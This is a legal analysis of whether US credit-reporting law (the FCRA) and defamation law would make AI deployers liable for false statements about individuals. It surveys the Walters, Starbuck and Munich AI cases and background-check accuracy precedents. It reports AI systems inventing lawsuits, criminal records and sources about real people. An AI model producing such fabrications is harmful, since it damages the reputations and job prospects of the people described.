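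According to PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation*, the court reasoned that an Overview combines and restructures its sources, whereas a normal results page is a ranked list of links with short previews. The legal scholar Natali Helberger, whom PPC Land quotes, says the court also noted that an ordinary search for the publishers' names did not bring up similar accusations, so Google could not say it was only passing them on. She adds that the court thought the internet depended on search engines, but not on AI Overviews, to help people navigate large amounts of information.

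That last argument is debatable, since many people now use Overviews for the same purpose. The argument about synthesis is stronger, because if Google's system writes a sentence that no source contains, nobody else can take responsibility for it. A similar distinction, between a directory and a finished paragraph, mattered for LinkedIn's Reference Search.

An American court could not simply copy the ruling. Security Management reports that the German court also denied AI statements free-speech protection because an algorithm produces them. The publishers sought an injunction rather than damages, and German law does not require proof of fault for one. The ruling is not final. Helberger calls it a "preliminary decision", and Google announced an appeal.

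### An invented lawsuit against Mark Walters

The leading American ruling concerns a false accusation that ChatGPT made up about Mark Walters, a radio host. In 2023 the journalist Fred Riehl gave ChatGPT a link to a legal complaint on the website of the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group, and asked for a summary. ChatGPT answered that the foundation's founder was suing Walters for embezzling money as the foundation's treasurer. Walters had nothing to do with the lawsuit and had never been the treasurer. When Riehl asked for more, ChatGPT invented further details.

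Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia. The judge denied OpenAI's motion to dismiss without giving reasons, as Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* notes. But on May 19, 2025, after the parties had exchanged evidence, Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI without a trial. She relied on three grounds, each sufficient on its own.

The first reason Walters lost was that nobody had taken the statement as fact. ChatGPT came with warnings that it could be wrong, and Riehl, who had access to the complaint, did not believe the summary. The second was that Walters had not shown fault. He argued that OpenAI was negligent because it released a system it knew would sometimes make things up. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) reports that the judge said this would amount to strict liability, which makes a company liable for every error, however careful it was. Walters was also a public figure, at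 least on gun rights, and could not show actual malice. Finally, he could not recover any damages.

Gibson Dunn, the law firm that represented OpenAI, says the court adopted all of its arguments, including that OpenAI was not negligent because it led the industry in reducing hallucinations and took great care to warn users about those that remained.

This part of the ruling is the most worrying for Keller. As a private person he would only have to prove negligence, but under this reasoning he couldn't do that just by showing that the system described him falsely and that its developer knew such errors happen. He would have to identify something that a careful company would have done and this one didn't. His evidence on the other points could be much better than Walters's, though. The manager doesn't have a court file, and if she rejects him after reading the answer, she presumably believed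 it. A Georgia trial court's decision also doesn't bind Ohio courts.

The disclaimer is a weaker defense than it may appear. Eugene Volokh, a law professor who follows these cases on Reason's *Large Libel Models* page, argues that a statement can be defamatory even when readers know it has a considerable risk of being wrong. A neighbor who says "I'm not certain, but I heard Keller stole from his last employer" has also warned that the claim may be false, but the manager may still reject Keller to be safe.

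### Twenty-two statements about Robby Starbuck

In the suit by Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist and filmmaker, the warnings ran in both directions. Google says it warned its users, and Starbuck says he warned Google. His account of those warnings, which the court had to accept as true for the time being, begins with Bard, the predecessor of Google's Gemini:

1. In December 2023 he learned that Bard was linking him to a white supremacist. He posted about it on X, tagging Google and its chief executive, and an employee contacted him the same day.
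2. In February 2024 he posted again. Two days later the employee wrote that she had tried to help without success and had resigned.
3. On July 31 and August 12, 2025, he sent letters, which Google's legal department received.
4. Between August 14 and October 17, 2025, Google's AI tools made the 22 statements over which he sued on October 22.

According to the statements, several women had accused Starbuck of sexual assault, and he had stalked an ex-wife who does not exist, shot a man in the leg, and been convicted of assault in 2001. One statement included the judgment that he posed an unacceptable level of risk to children because of his "confirmed criminal record". A background report with that judgment would probably keep an applicant from getting a job in a school. Starbuck says that all the statements were false and that the systems invented their sources. Google has not argued that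 any of the statements were true.

Google asked Adams to dismiss the case, and on July 24, 2026 she refused. Delaware's standard at this stage is unusually low. The plaintiff's account only has to be possible, not probable, and the judge must resolve doubts in the plaintiff's favor. Much of what Adams accepted may therefore be rejected later in the case.

Starbuck offers two kinds of evidence that other people saw the statements. He describes two people, without naming them, who approached him about things Google's AI had told them. He also alleges that the AI said it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that he was asking the court to distrust everything the system said except this. Adams replied that it was possible the system kept track of its users and had counted correctly. That may be right procedurally, but the number is nearly worthless as evidence,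 because a chatbot does not normally have access to other people's conversations and a precise figure with no source is typical of a fabrication.

The same goes for the AI's supposed confession to a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. Adams called the theory "sensational" but said she would not disregard it before the parties had exchanged evidence (Claims Journal, 2026). When Starbuck sued, a Google spokesman said that a creative enough user can get a chatbot to say something misleading. The full transcripts should show whether that happened here.

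The letters, which both predate all 22 statements, are better evidence. Neither side had shown them to Adams, but she considered it possible that they listed the same falsehoods and reached the people who could have stopped the statements. If the letters contained only general complaints, Google will argue that it could not have foreseen a story about a shooting.

Adams distinguished *Walters* mainly on timing, since Judge Cason had seen evidence and she had seen none. She also noted that Delaware, unlike Georgia, does not ask whether the reader actually believed the statement. She left several larger questions open:

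- Google accepted, for this motion only, that AI output can be defamatory, so she did not rule on it.
- She did not decide what effect a disclaimer has, because she could not tell which warnings users had seen.
- She did not decide whose state of mind counts when a system writes the text, though she was not convinced that the legal department could be ruled out.
- She did not choose between Delaware and Tennessee law, because the suit survived under both.

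Starbuck had earlier sued Meta over similar statements by its AI, and the two sides settled in August 2025.

### The cases side by side

The last column of the table assumes that a law like the FCRA treated the deployer as a reporting agency and the summary as a consumer report, including in Canada and Germany.

| Case | Whose facts | Complaint before the suit | Known decision because of the summary | Status in late 2026 | Claim if the FCRA applied |
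|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battle v. Microsoft | A near-namesake's | None known | None; he alleges professional harm | In arbitration since October 2024, result unknown | Probably, but also in arbitration |
| Keene v. Google | Probably Larry Hall's | From May 2025 | None known | Part of the case continues | Probably |
| MacIsaac v. Google | A man's with the same surname | None known | Canceled concert | He ended the suit | Probably, and the strongest |
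| Munich publishers v. Google | Other firms' | February 2026 | None known | Injunction; Google announced an appeal | No, because they are companies |
| Walters v. OpenAI | Nobody's | None known | None | Judgment for OpenAI | Doubtful |
| Starbuck v. Google | Nobody's, he says | From December 2023 | None known | Google must defend the suit | Probably |

Only MacIsaac could point to a decision that someone made against him because of the summary, and only because the organizers told him their reason. An applicant whom an employer rejects without explanation has no such evidence. The difficulty of finding out probably also explains why so many of the plaintiffs are public figures or businesses, since they look themselves up or have followers or customers who do. Keller would face a lower standard of fault than Keene or Starbuck, but he is much less likely to learn that he has a case. The FCRA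 addresses this problem by requiring notice of adverse action, and defamation law has no equivalent.

The statute also does not require public figures to prove actual malice, so Keene and Starbuck could argue about whether Google's procedures were reasonable rather than about what anyone at Google knew. Their complaints might count as disputes, which a reporting agency generally has 30 days to investigate. Of the 22 statements about Starbuck, 17 date from within 30 days of his first letter, and five came later. MacIsaac would have received a copy of the summary before the organizers canceled if booking a musician counts as employment, which is uncertain for an independent contractor.

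Applying the FCRA would do little or nothing for the plaintiffs in two of the cases. The publishers would have no claim, because the act protects only individuals. The only known reader of the false statements about Walters was a journalist who wasn't deciding whether to hire him or lend him money, and who didn't believe what he read. At most, Walters could complain that OpenAI had supplied a report to someone without a permissible purpose. Battle would have a good claim on accuracy, but he would still have had to arbitrate it, because Microsoft's arbitration clause extends to claims under any "statute, or regulation".

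Applying the FCRA to AI systems would also limit plaintiffs' ability to sue for defamation. Section 610 largely shields reporting agencies from defamation suits over information that people learn about through the statute's disclosures, unless the agency acted with malice or a willful intent to injure. Keller would get his notice and a right to dispute the theft conviction, but he might then have to prove malice to win a defamation suit, which he doesn't have to do now as a private person.

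## What "maximum possible accuracy" means

If the FCRA covered the AI answer about Thomas Keller, he could sue under section 607(b) (15 U.S.C. 1681e(b)), which requires consumer reporting agencies to follow "reasonable procedures to assure maximum possible accuracy".

In *Bibbs v. Trans Union LLC* (2022), the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Pennsylvania, said that a person suing for negligence must prove that the report contained inaccurate information, that the agency's failure to follow reasonable procedures led to the inaccuracy, that the person was injured, and that the inaccurate entry caused the injury. If the report has no inaccuracy, the agency wins, however careless its methods were. The statute does not define accuracy, so judges have had to decide whether it means literal truth or something more.

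### True entries that mislead

A report is accurate on the literal reading, which lawyers call technical accuracy, if every entry in it is true. The other reading also requires that the entries not mislead. A standard example, from a 1986 appeals decision, is a report that someone was "involved" in a credit card scam when that person was one of the victims. That entry is accurate only on the literal reading, because it is true but misleading.

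Christopher Twumasi-Ankrah says he lost his job as an Uber driver because of a report of this kind. The Sixth Circuit's *Christopher Twumasi-Ankrah v. Checkr, Inc* (2020) recounts his allegations. Checkr, a reporting agency, asked Ohio's Bureau of Motor Vehicles for his driving history and told Uber that he had been in three accidents. The bureau lists every accident a driver is involved in, regardless of fault. Twumasi-Ankrah was the victim of a hit-and-run in one of the three, and a court had found him not guilty of a traffic offense connected with another. He sent Checkr the documents, but it refused to change the report.

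The trial court dismissed his case because he had been in the accidents. The Sixth Circuit, whose rulings bind federal courts in Ohio, revived it. The court held that information is inaccurate if it is "patently incorrect" or so misleading that one could expect it to harm the person. All three judges agreed that the words "maximum possible" require more than literal truth. The majority added that nearby provisions let people dispute a report's "completeness" as well as its accuracy, and that furnishers already had a duty not to create misleading impressions. It would be odd to hold the agencies to a lower standard than furnishers, since the agencies' bad behavior was the reason for the law.

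The judges disagreed about how Uber would have understood the report. Judge Kethledge, who joined the majority, doubted that the word "accidents" implied fault and thought the claim was plausible, "albeit barely". Judge Bush, who dissented, thought a large transportation company would know what an accident entry from Ohio means, especially since the report listed traffic violations separately and none of them matched an accident.

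The literal reading now has little support. According to the Sixth Circuit, every federal appeals court to decide the question by 2020 had rejected that reading. In July 2026, the Seventh Circuit again described accuracy as "both truth and completeness" in *Sykes v. Experian Information Solutions, Inc.*

Even under the broader reading, an unclear entry is not always inaccurate. In *Bibbs*, three people's student loan accounts were closed but still labeled "Account 120 Days Past Due". The Third Circuit held that a court must read the whole report, and the rest of it showed that the accounts were closed and had a balance of zero. According to a March 2026 ruling by a federal court in Illinois, summarized in Hodges (2026), slight imprecision does not count as inaccuracy either. If an AI answer gives Keller ten years of experience when he has nine and a half, he probably has no claim.

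### The coach who shared his father's name

The best-known case on warnings is the Eleventh Circuit's *Erickson v. First Advantage Background Services Corp* (2020). Keith Erickson, then named Keith Dodgson, applied to be an assistant coach for his son's Little League team. He gave the league his date of birth, Social Security number and address, and agreed to a background check. His record was clean, but his estranged father, also named Keith Dodgson, was a registered sex offender in Pennsylvania.

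First Advantage, the reporting agency, had only names and years of birth for Pennsylvania's offenders. Its contract with Little League called for a name-only search wherever full dates of birth were missing. If the search found a record, the league had to check the state's website before treating it as the applicant's.

The search found the father's record. First Advantage wrote in its report that the record was "matched by First Name, Last Name ONLY" and "may not belong to your subject". It told the league to compare the photographs and personal details on Pennsylvania's website. It also sent Erickson a letter explaining that he shared a name with an offender and that the league knew the record might not be his.

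Erickson was humiliated and gave up coaching, although it was unclear whether anyone at Little League had seen the report. He and his wife changed the family's surname, and he had to explain the change to his military superiors. He sued, and at trial the judge ruled against him as soon as he had presented his evidence.

On appeal, Judge Grant worked through the phrase with dictionaries from the period:

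- "Maximum" means the highest degree attainable.
- "Possible" means within the powers of whoever is acting.
- "Accuracy" means "freedom from mistake or error".
- A "mistake" can be "a misunderstanding of the meaning or implication of something".

Grant concluded that information must be true and also unlikely to lead to a misunderstanding. Her last step is a little loose, because the dictionary definition refers to a misunderstanding by the person who makes the mistake, and she applied it to the person who reads the report. The Sixth Circuit reached the same result more directly by arguing from "completeness."

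The Eleventh Circuit then made the test an objective one. A report is misleading if it is likely to cause its "intended user" to take adverse action against the person. It is not enough that "some user somewhere could possibly squint at a report" and find a reason for doubt.

Erickson lost on both parts of the standard. The report was factually correct because someone with his name was on Pennsylvania's register, and First Advantage had not claimed that he was that person. It would not have misled Little League, because the league had agreed to name-only searches and knew it had to investigate further. But the court added that its decision was no "license to caveat one's way out of liability". A company cannot excuse a misleading headline with fine print or a vague remark such as "the criminal history cited may not be 100 percent accurate".

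First Advantage had the years of birth of Pennsylvania's offenders and could have ruled Erickson out by comparing them with his, since a father and son cannot share a birth year. But because the court found the report accurate, it never had to ask whether a reasonable company would have made that comparison.

### When a match implies identity

The Third Circuit had taken a stricter view of name matches in *Cortez v. Trans Union* (2010). A car dealership ordered a credit report on a customer named Cortez, born in May 1944. Trans Union's report included an alert that her name "matches" one on a Treasury Department list of people Americans may not do business with. The woman on the list was Sandra Quintero Cortes, born in June 1971. Trans Union argued that "match" meant only "possible match". The court upheld a jury's verdict against the company, because the dealership had asked about one particular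 customer and would naturally take the answer to be about her.

Trans Union's clients had also promised by contract not to reject anyone solely because of such an alert, but the court did not think a private contract could change what federal law requires. Little League's contract did help First Advantage, but as evidence of what the league understood.

*Davis v. Direct Screening*, a 2024 case in the Eastern District of Pennsylvania, raises the question of how much a warning can do when the user has no such understanding. Ryan Ellis Davis applied for a job at a plumbing company, and Direct Screening's report on him showed two 1999 child sexual abuse cases. The cases belonged to another Ryan Davis with exactly the same birthday. That man was white and the applicant was not, and the address in the report was garbled. The plumbing company turned the applicant down.

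The judge ruled for Direct Screening without a trial. The record had no middle name. There was a notice that the state courts did not vouch for anyone's identity, and a warning at the end of the report that reports on people with common names may include records of others with the same name and date of birth. In the judge's view, the report was what it was presented as, the results of a search for a name and date of birth. He said he was "constrained" to rule this way.

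That stretches *Erickson* a good deal. First Advantage attached its warning to one record and told an informed customer what to check, whereas Direct Screening's notice about common names came at the end and covered every record. Little League had agreed in advance to do its own research, but nothing in the ruling suggests that the plumbing company had. The rejection is also at least some evidence of how an ordinary employer reads such a report, though an objective test does not depend on what one employer did. A district court's decision does not bind other courts, and a judge who gave more weight to *Cortez* could well have let a jury decide.

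### Errors that depend on a legal question

Agencies have also argued that a report is not inaccurate if the error depends on a point of law. In the Second Circuit's *Sessa v. Trans Union, LLC* (2023), Gia Sessa had leased a Subaru with an option to buy it for about $19,444 when the lease ended. A lender reported that sum as a payment she owed, and Trans Union put it in her credit report. The trial court called this a contract dispute and held that an agency is liable only if its report differs from the information it was given.

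The Second Circuit rejected that rule. An error counts if it is "objectively and readily verifiable", and anyone who read Sessa's lease could see that she did not owe the money. The court contrasted her case with an earlier one that involved an unresolved legal question, whether a bankruptcy had wiped out a student loan. The CFPB's *Sessa v. Trans Union, LLC*, a page on the brief it filed jointly with the FTC, makes the related point that a lender's information does not become accurate because an agency passes it on unaltered.

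The test can be hard on people whose main evidence is their own word. In the Tenth Circuit's *Ward v. National Credit Systems* (2026), a man's daughter had rented an apartment in his name and left rent unpaid. A jury awarded him $500,000 against the debt collector, a furnisher that had kept reporting the debt as his. The appeals court overturned the award because the collector could not readily verify whether he had gone along with the fraud.

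Most of the errors that matter for Keller would pass this test, since a court file shows whether a conviction exists and often whose it is. A claim that he "cheated" a former employer would be harder to challenge if the employer insists on it and he denies it. People disagree about whether reporting an expunged conviction is inaccurate. The National Consumer Law Center's *Amicus Brief Doe v. InformData* (2026) argues that it is, because a record no longer exists once a court has removed it from public view. On the literal reading, a company could answer that the conviction did happen.

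### Four sentences about Thomas Keller

The table applies both readings to four invented AI answers, on the assumption that the FCRA covers them.

| AI answer | The facts | Literal reading | Must also not mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Thomas Keller is a logistics supervisor who coaches youth soccer. He pleaded guilty to theft in 2019." | The supervisor has no record; another Thomas Keller pleaded guilty | Inaccurate | Inaccurate |
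| "Police arrested Thomas Keller for assault in 2021." | They did, and a jury acquitted him | Accurate | Probably inaccurate |
| "A person of this name was convicted of theft in 2019." | True of another Thomas Keller | Accurate | Uncertain; depends on the reader and the rest of the answer |
| "Thomas Keller went to prison for fraud", above the notice "AI can make mistakes" | There was no such case | Inaccurate | Inaccurate |

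The merged biography fails because "He" makes the second sentence a claim about the supervisor. The deployer could not rely on *Davis*. The report in that case listed the criminal record under its own heading, and the judge could describe it as a search result, but the biography presents the conviction as part of one man's life.

Keller's claim about the arrest depends on the answer's omission of his acquittal. An employer who reads only that the police arrested Keller for assault will probably suspect that he did it, much as Uber allegedly assumed that its driver had caused the accidents. The acquittal is in the court file, so it is easy to verify. If the answer mentioned the acquittal in its next sentence, *Bibbs* would require a court to read the two sentences together, and Keller would probably lose.

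The sentence about "a person of this name" is the hardest of the four. It would be accurate for a user like Little League, which ordered a name-only search. But the manager in Columbus asked who Thomas Keller is and would expect the answer to be about him, as the dealership did with Cortez. The deployer would have a much better case if the answer continued: "Only the name matches. Compare the date of birth in the court record before you assume this is the same man."

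The invented prison term is false, so a court would not have to consider whether it misleads. A notice that AI can make mistakes does not change that, and the notice is at least as vague as the Eleventh Circuit's example of a remark that would not save a misleading report.

### Three courts on warnings

First Advantage's caveat worked, as did ChatGPT's general warnings in the Georgia case that Mark Walters lost, but Google's notice in Munich did not. According to Security Management, the Munich court considered it insufficient to tell users to verify the information themselves. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) reports that Google repeated the argument after it lost, saying "people can dig deeper and verify".

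| | *Erickson* | *Walters* | Munich publishers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | This record matches by name only; check the state's website | ChatGPT's answers can be wrong | Users should verify the answer |
| Reader | A customer that had agreed to do the checking | A journalist who had the real document and did not believe the answer | Anyone who searched |
| Legal question | Would the report mislead its intended user? | Did the reader take the statement as fact? | Is Google responsible for the statement? |
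| Effect of the warning | Helped make the report accurate | Helped defeat the defamation claim | Did not protect Google |

The three rulings conflict less than they seem to because each court answered a different question. In Georgia, which is in the Eleventh Circuit, a false sentence with a general notice below it could fail the FCRA's accuracy standard without being defamatory.

A general notice also does not help the manager decide which answers to doubt, because it accompanies true and false ones alike. "Dig deeper and verify" is poor advice when the system has matched the wrong person, because the linked page will seem to confirm the error. First Advantage told Little League to check whether the record belonged to the right man, a check that exposes this kind of error. To give a warning like that, an AI system has to track which details about Keller it has matched.

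### Who the intended user is when anyone can ask

First Advantage knew who would read its report and what that reader had agreed to do, whereas a chatbot's deployer has millions of users and usually doesn't know why they are asking. The deployer would have trouble arguing that its intended user is a curious person who has accepted terms that forbid using answers in hiring, and who therefore takes no adverse action against anyone. The accuracy duty applies only to consumer reports, and once a court has found that the answer is one, the deployer would struggle to deny that its readers include employers and landlords.

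The "reasonable reader" in *Bibbs* suits a public system better. The Third Circuit chose that term over "reasonable creditor" because employers and insurers use reports too, and the term covers everyone from banks to "local landlords". How much such a reader understands is debatable. Jeff Sovern, who teaches consumer law, reproduces the credit report from *Bibbs* and suggests that anyone who can't follow it may not be a reasonable reader. An AI answer is much easier to read than that report, but its readability can hide how little evidence there is that its sources describe the same person.

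It is also unclear what would count as the "whole report". The manager may see one paragraph, six links and a box for follow-up questions. If the acquittal appears only on a linked page, or only after she asks what happened next, the deployer will argue that it was available to her. A court should be reluctant to accept this, since people read a summary to avoid opening the linked pages.

Sometimes the reader does identify herself. If the manager types that she is filling a night-shift job and asks whether Keller has a record, the deployer is dealing with an employer who has not agreed to check anything.

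## What counts as reasonable procedures

If a court found the AI answer about Thomas Keller inaccurate, that finding alone would not win him the case. The FCRA does not impose strict liability, so an agency that followed reasonable procedures is not liable for the error.

### A test borrowed from negligence

In *McIntyre v. RentGrow, Inc.* (2022), Circuit Judge Selya compared a claim under section 607(b) to a "garden-variety negligence claim". Just as someone who slips on an icy sidewalk has to show that the owner should have cleared the ice, Keller would have to show that careless procedures led to the error and that the error harmed him.

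Courts decide how much care is enough by weighing the harm an error could do against the burden of preventing it, as Chief Judge McKee (2010) explained in *Sandra Cortez v. Trans Union, LLC*. In the earlier example of 1,000 applicants with names as common as Keller's, a search by name and date of birth found 100 correct criminal records and about 25 that belonged to other people. If an employee can find out whose record it is for $15, checking all 125 records costs $1,875, or $75 for each false record removed, which is little compared with a lost job. Doing the same research on all 1,000 applicants would cost $600 per false record and remove no more of them. An agency that skips the extra research on people with no matching record is therefore much easier to defend than one that never checks its matches.

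Courts disagree about whether a plaintiff must prove more than the error itself. According to McKee, some require further evidence that the agency's procedures were careless, some let a jury infer carelessness from the error, and others make the agency prove that its procedures were reasonable.

The choice matters most early in a case, when the applicant has seen the report but not how the company works. In November 2025, the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland let Dustin Thomas Smith, a Kentucky man, continue his suit based on little more than the report (*Dustin Smith v. SentryLink, LLC*). Smith had no criminal record, but the report listed 15 convictions, all from one Ohio county, under the names Dustin M. Smith and Dustin Michael Smith. SentryLink had marked the records with alerts such as "PLEASE NOTE MIDDLE INITIAL DIFFERENCE", so it had evidently noticed the problem and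 sent them anyway. The judge found it plausible that nobody had compared the report with easily available information. She also cited her circuit's view that juries should decide whether procedures were reasonable "in the overwhelming majority of cases".

### Why Austin Fraase lost

On June 25, 2026, the Eighth Circuit, which covers North Dakota and six other states, ruled against Austin Fraase, the parks worker in Fargo whose background check showed his twin brother's speeding ticket. His case did not go to a jury. Judge Kobes wrote that Advantage had reported inaccurate information and that the only question was whether its procedures were reasonable.

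Under the opinion's main rule, an agency is not liable for wrong information from a source it reasonably believes to be reputable, unless it has notice of "systemic problems". Advantage had used the North Dakota courts' official website. The court dismissed the site's notice of possible inaccuracies as boilerplate. Evidence that the site often merged two people's records might have changed the result, but Fraase had none.

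He also pointed out that the report contradicted itself, because its motor vehicle section showed a clean record. Advantage answered that the vendor behind that section did not always receive North Dakota's records, so the two sections often conflicted. That answer has some merit, because if the vendor's data has gaps, a missing ticket is weak evidence that there was no ticket.

Fraase argued that Advantage should have had written procedures for twins. The court doubted that such procedures would have helped, because he did not claim that Advantage knew he had a twin, and the "case jacket" on the website listed Austin as another name for Aaron. Both employees who ran the checks testified that they followed company policy, which was to report a record only if the full name and date of birth matched.

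His last argument concerned errors visible on the face of a record, which can require an agency to investigate further. The courts' internal docketing system showed different driver's license numbers for the two brothers. Nobody could show that Advantage's employees had seen those numbers, which was enough to defeat the argument. But Kobes added that different first names and license numbers would not have required further investigation anyway, because the court had grouped everything in one jacket. The decision did not depend on that remark, and it is hard to accept, since first names and license numbers are what distinguish twins in a record.

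Advantage had mailed Fraase notices of his right to dispute the reports, but he sued instead. If he had disputed them, the company would have learned about the brother. If the ticket had then appeared in a third report, Advantage could no longer have said it had no reason to doubt the website.

### When the agency makes the wrong link

In Fargo, a court had merged two people's records, and the agency copied the mistake. In the cases agencies have lost over mismatches, the public record was usually correct, but the agency attached it to the wrong person.

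In March 2005, Sandra Cortez went to buy a car in Colorado with a credit score of about 760. Her credit report linked her to a woman on a Treasury Department sanctions list, so she spent hours at the dealership while the staff talked about calling the FBI. According to McKee, Trans Union had her date of birth and Social Security number on file but sent only her name to the outside vendor that held the list. Trans Union then reported a match whenever the names were similar. The two women were 27 years apart in age and had different middle names and citizenships.

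Trans Union argued that it had simply passed on what the government published. The court rejected this defense because nobody disputed the government's list. Trans Union's mistake was linking Cortez to the list, and it could have avoided this by comparing two birth dates. Although Cortez got the car that evening, the jury awarded her $50,000 for anxiety, humiliation and lost sleep, and the appeals court upheld the award.

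Trans Union's name matching also affected many more people. A car dealer refused to sell to Sergio Ramirez after a credit check matched his first and last names to a name on the same list. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Privacy Law and Private Rights of Action* (2021), a legal summary for members of Congress, he sued on behalf of himself and 8,184 other people the company had sent mailings to about potential matches. A jury awarded the class $60 million, later reduced to $40 million, according to JD Supra's *Landmark Ruling in TransUnion v. Ramirez*. The Supreme Court overturned the award in 2021 on the question of who could sue, and did not hold that the name matching was reasonable.

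*Smith v. LexisNexis* (2016) is a harder case because LexisNexis compared more than names. David Alan Smith had to reapply for his job as a delivery driver when Great Lakes Wine and Spirits bought his employer. He gave Great Lakes his full name, but EPIC's *Smith v. LexisNexis Screening Solutions* explains that Great Lakes left out his middle name when it ordered the background check. LexisNexis's order form had a field for the middle name but did not require customers to fill it in.

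LexisNexis searched for a job applicant's criminal record by first name, last name and date of birth, and found the fraud convictions of David Oscar Smith. It had also obtained a credit report on the applicant, "David A. Smith", but nobody asked why the middle initials differed. Great Lakes withdrew its job offer and hired the applicant six weeks later, after he proved his identity.

LexisNexis argued that such discrepancies were too common to investigate. The trial judge replied that having too many discrepancies to deal with does not make an agency's failure to act reasonable. Ten years later, the Eighth Circuit accepted a similar excuse from Advantage. The best way to reconcile the cases is to note that an official source had told Advantage that Austin and Aaron were one person, whereas no source had told LexisNexis that David Alan was David Oscar.

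LexisNexis also offered evidence that 99.8 percent of its background reports were accurate, according to the Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog's *Sixth Circuit Reverses Punitive Award in FCRA Case*. This high rate is an average over all applicants, and accuracy could be much lower for people with names as common as David Smith. The Sixth Circuit upheld the finding of negligence but called it a "close call".

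| Case | What the agency compared | What it had or could have asked for | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraase | First name, last name, date of birth | A driving record without the ticket | Agency won without a trial |
| Cortez | Name | Date of birth, middle name | $50,000 for negligence and other violations, plus $100,000 in punitive damages |
| Ramirez | First and last name | Other personal details | $60 million, reduced to $40 million, then overturned |
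| Smith v. LexisNexis | First name, last name, date of birth | Middle name; middle initial in a credit report | $75,000 for negligence |
| Smith v. SentryLink | Unknown | Middle name, address | Suit can continue |

### Relying on a vendor

An agency that relies on a reputable source has less protection if the source is another company and the agency knows little about its methods. When Patricia McIntyre applied for an apartment in Philadelphia in 2017, the property manager ordered a report from RentGrow, the screening company that the Department of Justice sued in 2026. RentGrow bought its court records from a TransUnion subsidiary and did not look at the court files itself.

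The report listed court cases that three landlords had brought against McIntyre. It omitted that one landlord had withdrawn his complaint and that she had paid a judgment in another case more than two years earlier. The property manager turned her down. RentGrow updated the report within a month after she complained, but she still did not qualify for the apartment.

Selya concluded that a jury could find RentGrow's procedures unreasonable, because the company had no process for verifying the vendor's data and did not spot-check it. Over two years, consumers had disputed 6,194 of the 272,893 reports that contained civil court records, or about 2.3 percent. Of the 2,953 disputes about evictions, 2,526 led to a change in the report. TransUnion had largely stopped putting civil judgments in credit reports after a settlement with state attorneys general, but its subsidiary kept selling records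 of those judgments to companies like RentGrow.

Other evidence favored RentGrow. It had tested samples from competing vendors and found its own vendor the most reliable, it filtered out nearly a quarter of the records it received, and it corrected McIntyre's report promptly. The low dispute rate is less reassuring than it looks, since people can only dispute a report they know about. Also, 85 percent of eviction disputes ended in a change, which suggests that those who complained were usually right about something.

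### Public records in job reports

Section 613 of the FCRA (15 U.S.C. 1681k) adds a rule for job reports that contain public records likely to hurt an applicant's chances, such as arrests, convictions, lawsuits and tax liens. The agency must either notify the applicant, when it sends the report, that it is reporting such records and to whom, or maintain "strict procedures" to ensure the records are complete and up to date. A record is up to date if it shows the current status in the public file.

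Suppose a court expunged Keller's conviction last month and the agency searched a database that it updates every quarter. Under section 607(b), the agency could argue that quarterly updates are reasonable. Under the strict-procedures option, it would have a poor defense, because the conviction had already been expunged when the agency reported it. An agency with a large database may prefer to send the notice instead. The rule would not have helped McIntyre, because it applies only to reports for employment.

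### The opinion on name-only matching

In 2021 the CFPB issued an opinion that any consumer reporting agency that matched records to people by name alone violated section 607(b), even if its other procedures were sound. It withdrew the opinion in May 2025.

Withdrawing the opinion did not make name-only matching lawful, and *Cortez* remains binding in the Third Circuit. But an agency can sometimes report a name-only match without violating the act, as First Advantage did when it checked the Little League coach. Courts now again decide case by case whether such a match violates the act.

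### Negligent and willful violations

For a negligent violation, a person can recover actual damages and attorney's fees. The statute sets no minimum or maximum, and someone who cannot prove harm gets nothing. For a willful violation, the person can recover $100 to $1,000 instead of actual damages, plus attorney's fees and any punitive damages the court allows.

Willful violations include reckless ones as well as deliberate ones. Under the Supreme Court's 2007 decision in *Safeco*, which Selya summarizes, a company is reckless if it takes an unjustifiably high risk of violating the statute and either knows of the risk or should know because it is so obvious. The statute requires companies to notify customers when a credit report leads to an "increase" in their premium, and Safeco, an insurer, thought this did not apply to new customers. The Court decided that this reading was wrong but not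 objectively unreasonable, because the text was unclear and no appeals court or authoritative agency guidance had addressed the issue. It is therefore hard to punish a company for getting a legal question wrong when it is the first to face it.

McIntyre recovered nothing, even though a jury could have found RentGrow's procedures unreasonable. Her negligence claim failed because she had no evidence of actual damages, so she had to show that RentGrow was reckless. She relied on a 2015 CFPB publication that criticized agencies for not auditing their suppliers of public records. The First Circuit thought the publication's four paragraphs on the subject were too vague to warn RentGrow that its own procedures were inadequate.

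Smith's jury awarded him $300,000 in punitive damages. The trial judge cut this to $150,000, and the Sixth Circuit removed it because, as Justia's *Smith v. LexisNexis Screening Sols., Inc* (2016) notes, there was not enough evidence of willfulness. Cortez kept $100,000 in punitive damages, which the trial judge had cut from the jury's award of $750,000. The jury found Trans Union only negligent about accuracy, but willful in how it handled her disputes and what it withheld from her file. McKee was "troubled" by the trial judge's reasoning but could not restore the original sum because Cortez had accepted the lower one to avoid a second trial on damages.

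The $100 minimum makes willfulness far more important in class actions. If a company has made the same mistake about thousands of people, few may be able to prove a loss, but all can claim the fixed amount. For the 8,185 people in Ramirez's class, these fixed statutory damages could total at most about $8.2 million. The original $60 million award consisted of statutory and punitive damages, according to Crowell & Moring's *US Supreme Court Reverses Class Action Award Against TransUnion*, so at least $51 million must have been punitive.

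### Who can sue after *Ramirez*

The Constitution lets federal courts decide only "Cases" and "Controversies", and the Supreme Court has long read this to require a plaintiff to have suffered a concrete injury. In *Ramirez*, five of the nine justices held that a violation of the FCRA is not in itself such an injury. The company had sent potential creditors reports with the alert for 1,853 class members. The Court compared their injury to the reputational harm in defamation and let them sue. The other 6,332 could not sue for damages in federal court because no creditor had seen the misleading alerts in their files. Justice Thomas, who dissented with three colleagues, thought the violation of a legal right was enough.

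Keller can probably show a concrete injury if the manager in Columbus receives a background report on him that includes another man's theft conviction, but probably not if he finds the conviction in his own file before anyone has ordered a report, even though that is the best time to find it. Most people who discover a mistake early would have to rely on a dispute.

The constitutional limit does not bind state courts, where FCRA plaintiffs can also sue. *California Courts of Appeal Split on Standing Requirement* (Fliegel and Simons, 2026) reported in August that a California appeals court had ruled that these plaintiffs need no concrete injury. That ruling conflicts with other appellate authority in the state.

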